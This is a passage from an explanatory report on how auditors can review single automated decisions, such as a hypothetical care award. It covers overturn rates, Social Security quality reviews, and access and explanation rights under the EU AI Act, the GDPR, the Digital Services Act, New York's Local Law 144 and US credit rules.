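Such a sample would take little work to review, given the number of decisions it covers. The reviewers should also record whether they relied on evidence the insurer did not have, so that nobody counts a decision as a mistake just because new evidence changed it.

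In newer figures from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, insurers denied 12% of standard requests, and 67% of appeals succeeded. Because the 12% covers only standard requests, it does not show that denials have risen from 7.7%. Among the largest insurers, appeal success rates ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to 93% at Centene, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. Centene may have wrongly refused more requests, or it may be more willing to reverse its decisions, so we can't tell from these rates alone which insurer's original decisions were better.

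The same caution applies to the out-of-court bodies that settle content moderation disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act. They hear only the disputes that users bring, which are a tiny and unrepresentative share of what platforms remove. If a body finds for the user whenever a platform fails to send it the disputed post, its overturn rate includes cases where nobody examined the post. Those rulings would resemble Michigan's automatic reversals for people who had not replied.

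Overturn rates still help the auditor choose which cases to check. If most appeals about night-time supervision succeed at Mrs Lind's agency, the auditor should draw extra cases involving night-time supervision, including ones that nobody appealed.

### Disability decisions: review as a routine

The US Social Security Administration has a permanent programme for reviewing the quality of its disability decisions. Applicants who disagree with a decision can have a judge inside the agency decide the claim afresh, and can then go to the agency's Appeals Council. Federal rules also let the Council review random or targeted samples of judges' decisions, including those nobody has appealed.

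*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Council made its reviews more consistent. Reviewers had written their analyses in many different formats, and often judged quality by whether the final outcome was acceptable. The Council adopted a narrower definition of a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. It then built an electronic form that took reviewers through the policy step by step, using a decision tree that covered about 2,000 types of decision.

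Because the form recorded each kind of error separately, the Council's staff could count them. They charted which errors were common in which hearing offices, and carried out "focused reviews" of how particular judges had assessed evidence and applied policy. Nearly all the errors they found were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to a result the policy allowed. An auditor who looked only at final outcomes would have missed most of these shortcuts. The agency responded with training, and rewrote procedures that people had misread because of vague wording.

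Glaze and colleagues also warn against measuring quality by the share of decisions that reviewers send back, because reviewers differ too. If stricter reviewers take over, the share can rise without any change in the judges' work. An agency can detect such differences by having two people each review some of the same files separately, as with the reserved cases.

Mrs Lind's agency could run a smaller programme by checking 25 randomly chosen awards each month. If it found no errors in a year, those 300 cases would support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. The agency should also check extra cases from people who have recently been in hospital, and record how far each award is from the assessors' median to show whether awards tend to be too high or too low. If it replaces the model in July, the count has to start again because the awards from January to June came from a different system.

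## What must companies and agencies let an auditor see?

To check Mrs Lind's award, the auditor needs the log of 16 March, the exact version of the model and some other people's files for comparison. If her agency refuses to hand these over, the auditor needs a law or contract that compels it to. Most laws on automated decisions give access to someone other than an independent auditor, usually a regulator or the person affected. The table covers the EU's AI Act, its privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR) and its Digital Services Act, and two American rules.

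| Law | Who gets access | What they can see | Does it reach one decision? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, records | Regulators | Logs, documents and training data; sometimes code | Only if a regulator looks into it | Main duties start in December 2027 |
| AI Act, explanation | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes | Doubtful before December 2027 |
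| GDPR, access | The person affected | How the system used her data | Yes, if the decision was automated | In force |
| Digital Services Act | An auditor the platform hires | The platform's data and premises | No | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An auditor the employer or supplier hires | Selection rates by sex and race | No | In force |
| US credit rules | The applicant | The main reasons for a refusal | Yes | In force |

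### What the AI Act requires organisations to record

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Its list of these, Annex III, includes software that screens job applicants, estimates a person's creditworthiness or helps a public authority decide who gets essential benefits and services. If Mrs Lind's agency were in the EU, its model would probably be on the list. Fixed-rule software may fall outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. An agency running a scheme like Robodebt might therefore have no duty under the Act to keep a log.

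*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for benefits or loan systems, so a log could comply without showing why the model proposed 22 hours.

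The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An agency that kept its logs for only six months could delete the entries of 16 March in mid-September. If Mrs Lind complained in August and an auditor started work in October, the log would be gone. But six months is hard to defend as a suitable period when her award runs for a year. Banks keep their logs under financial services law instead.

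None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the duties for systems on Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also explains. A high-risk system already in use on the starting date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A care agency that bought its model in 2026 could therefore have until 2030, and a private lender that never significantly changes its model's design might never have to comply.

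### Who can inspect a system under the AI Act?

The Act gives its strongest powers to *market surveillance authorities*, the national regulators that enforce it. Suppliers must give an authority full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and testing data, where the authority needs this for its work. The authority can see the source code only if it needs to do so to assess whether the system complies, and if tests based on the documents and data were not enough to determine this.

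Mrs Lind suspects that her sex affected her award, so a national equality body might help her. Under Osborne Clarke's version of the Act, such a body can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not show whether the system broke discrimination law, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The test could include changing her sex in the file and rerunning the model. This power is the closest in the Act to what an auditor of one decision needs, but it covers only systems on Annex III, and the equality body has to take an interest in the case.

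Mrs Lind could also complain to the market surveillance authority herself. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act doesn't say it must decide each one. An independent auditor whom she or the agency engaged would have none of these powers.

### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so a caseworker's signature would not remove the right.

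It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, an organisation can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The exemption for older systems seems to cover Article 86 too, so Mrs Lind's agency may not have to give an explanation until 2030.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A contributor to AlgoSoc expects this right to explanation to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR already provides a similar right for decisions that a computer makes alone.

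In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her a poor risk. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at that rating.

The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed 2,000 euros less. An auditor can check that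 statement with a counterfactual test.

Because of the words "actually applied", a language model's self-explanation may not meet this requirement. Mrs Lind's agency would be sending her a self-explanation if it forwarded the model's paragraph about "moderate needs". The judgment concerned a credit score, and the court did not say how an organisation should explain a system whose workings the organisation itself cannot describe.

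Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision generally did.

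The GDPR right would help Mrs Lind only if the decision about her counts as automated. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If Mrs Lind's caseworker accepted nearly all of the model's proposals within a minute, she could argue that the proposal in her case was the decision. If the caseworker read her file and reached an independent view, the right probably would not apply. She can share any explanation she receives with the auditor.

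### Audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to their premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the company publishes the report without confidential information.

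These auditors have far better access than anyone reviewing Mrs Lind's award is likely to get. But they judge whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as giving users reasons for removing posts. An auditor may test this by examining a sample of removals. A positive opinion on the platform's system for giving reasons would not show that the platform was right to remove a particular post. To challenge the removal, the user would have to complain to the platform or take the dispute to an out-of-court body.

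The platform chooses and pays its auditors, but the Act also regulates them. Auditors may not have provided the platform with related non-audit services in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

### What New York's bias audits calculate

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has carried out a *bias audit* within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

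If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the *selection rate* of each group, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. Each group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and the tool selects 150 women and 200 men. The women's rate is 30%, the men's is 40%, and the women's impact ratio is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

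If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law does not require ratios by age or disability. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 falls below the regulators' 80% guideline but still meets the law's audit requirement by having the audit done and publishing the summary. Other discrimination laws still apply.

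A bias audit doesn't show whether the tool treated one applicant acceptably. Suppose the tool rejected a well-qualified woman and selected a much weaker one. If it had selected the stronger woman instead, the women's selection rate would still be 30% and the ratio still 0.75. A tool that chose at random would tend to get ratios close to 1, the best possible result, although none of its decisions would have anything to do with the job. The calculation leaves out qualifications, so even a low ratio does not prove that sex affected a particular rejection.

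Applicants can find out which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and can ask what type of data it uses and where the data came from. The law does not entitle them to their own score or the reasons for a rejection. An auditor reviewing one rejection can treat a poor ratio as a reason to run a counterfactual test, but should not skip the test just because the ratio is good.

### How New York enforced the law

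The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. City rules define this narrowly, as when the employer relies on the output alone or gives it more weight than any other factor. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool is not covered does not have to publish anything.

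In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

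Complaints are a poor way to find violations because applicants seldom know that software screened them, especially if the employer never sent the notice. The Comptroller's figures show that an official count of violations can depend heavily on how thoroughly the regulator checks. The figures cover missing audits and notices, so they do not measure how many applicants the tools treated unfairly.

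### Illinois, California and credit refusals

An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against applicants or workers, and requires them to tell people when they use it for hiring and similar decisions. It does not require employers to have their tools audited.

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. They do not require an audit, but an employer accused of discrimination can point to its own bias testing, and a court or agency can consider how good the testing was. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will give people a right to ask how a business used automated technology to make an important decision about them, such as refusing them a loan or a job. The business may leave out trade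 secrets. The right does not cover decisions in which a person was properly involved or decisions by public agencies.

Another California law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It does not cover decisions about individual applicants, so a developer could comply fully while an agency used its model to make unacceptable care awards.

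An older federal rule is more useful for auditing a single decision. A lender that refuses a consumer credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, and must keep the application records for 25 months. The rule applies whether a person or a model made the decision. An auditor can therefore compare the stated reasons with those records, although the rule gives the auditor no right to test the model.

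### What keeps auditors out

Suppliers often refuse access to protect trade secrets. Source code and model parameters can be valuable to a competitor, but an auditor can often review a single decision without them. If the agency's instructions to the model cap proposals at 25 hours, that cap is part of how the agency treats applicants, and a competitor would gain little from learning it. The auditor should ask the supplier to justify secrecy for each item instead of accepting it for the whole system.

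Other people's privacy is a better reason for caution. To investigate Mrs Lind's remark about the man on her street, the auditor would have to read his medical details. Removing his name would not protect him, because she knows who he is. Removing his diagnosis would protect him better but make the comparison useless. The auditor should read the full file in confidence and report only the conclusion. Mrs Lind would learn something about him even from a sentence such as "his needs differ from yours", so the auditor may be able to tell her only that the comparison did not change the finding, which she would have to trust without seeing the evidence.

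The records may also belong to a company that has no contract with the agency. Suppose the agency buys its care software from one firm, which sends each file to another firm that runs the language model. The agency can demand records from its supplier, but probably not from the firm running the model. The AI Act's logging duties do not fully solve this, because suppliers and users must keep only the logs they control.

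Auditors who work without the organisation's permission also face legal risks. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* describes *sock puppet* audits, in which an auditor creates fake accounts to see how a system treats different people. For example, an auditor could test whether a hiring tool rejects a woman but accepts a man with the same CV. In the United States, the auditor may break the site's terms of service and may fear prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) reports that auditors continued to worry about this law even after courts had narrowed it.

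### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that the agency chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it, because the agency might hire someone else next time. Lam and colleagues still count such an auditor as independent if it is subject to rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, and they note that companies normally pay their financial auditors. Possible safeguards include banning the auditor from selling other services to the client, making it legally liable for false assurance, and letting the government select it. Most of these researchers work for BABL AI, a firm that has done audits under Local Law 144, so they have a stake in this view.

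The auditor can test the system directly, or the organisation can do the testing and submit documents for the auditor to check. Lam and colleagues chose the second approach for their Local Law 144 criteria, although they acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. For a disputed award, an auditor who checks only the agency's documents would depend on the agency to have run the right tests.

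The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example of how little a paid assessment can reveal. American regulators sometimes require a company to get an outside assessment of its privacy practices. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it in several cases during the same period, some of which suggested it had broken wiretapping law. The assessors compared Google with its own goals instead of an outside standard, so their independence alone would not have made the assessment useful.

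Secrecy makes a weak audit harder to detect. Lam and colleagues report that most AI audits are never published, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. In an individual case, the auditor could give the criterion, tests and finding to the person affected, and publish a version without her personal details.

### Ways to give auditors access

*Secure inspection* lets an auditor examine confidential material without taking it away. The supplier could provide a locked-down computer on which the auditor reads the logs and reruns Mrs Lind's file, and the auditor would leave with only the results. The AI Act allows regulators similar access remotely. The main objection is that nobody else can check the auditor's work. The supplier also controls the computer, so it could watch which tests the auditor runs or provide a different version of the model. The auditor can reduce the risk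 of being given a different version by rerunning some past cases whose outputs the agency already holds.

Accreditation would help agencies and courts tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the researcher Deb Raji proposes a national board that would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. Certified auditors would get access to company data through a regulator, possibly the Federal Trade Commission. Farley and Lansang also want professional auditors, common standards and government oversight, and would make audits compulsory. In their hypothetical example, an insurer charges more in some parts of town. An auditor can find the pattern by testing from outside, but needs inside access to trace it to old accident data.

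Raji concedes that the field had no professional standards in 2021, and in 2024 Lam and colleagues still found no consensus on how to perform an audit. A board cannot usefully certify auditors without a standard, and a vague standard may do harm, as the laboratory reports on DNA software showed. Accreditation could also favour large firms that already work for the companies they would audit. For Mrs Lind's case, it would have to cover knowledge of home care as well as software, because a good software tester may not know how much help a woman with poor balance needs.

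A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and charge the audited organisation, so that the organisation could not choose its own auditor. The amended AI Act already has a limited version of this. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may appoint independent auditors to help it supervise certain systems, including many whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can also order companies to keep relevant data and documents. However, these powers are for enforcing the Act, not for resolving individual disputes. Regulators may also lack the staff or the will to use such powers well, as New York's experience suggests. A government that appoints auditors to check its own agencies has a conflict of interest too, so it would be better for an ombudsman or court to appoint the auditors of public decisions.

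British public authorities have a *duty of candour*, which requires them to explain the relevant facts to a court. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) proposes making algorithmic auditing part of this duty, so that judges learn how a system works and what data it uses. It also calls for compulsory impact assessments before the government uses a system, because people often discover automated decisions only after something has gone wrong. The proposal would give an individual claimant much better evidence than she can demand today.

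But the duty of candour applies only once somebody goes to court, which Mrs Lind may be unable to afford, and it does not bind private lenders or employers. An agency also cannot disclose what it does not know or what its supplier refuses to provide. Finally, the duty relies on officials being honest, and in the Robodebt affair officials gave the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of their own legal advice.

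An agency can remove some of these obstacles before it buys a system. It can require the supplier, and any company the supplier relies on, to keep the logs and the exact model version until the deadline for challenging a decision has passed, and to give an auditor access under agreed terms. A small care agency may not be able to impose these requirements on a large AI company. If it buys the system anyway, it may later be unable to defend the decisions it makes with it.
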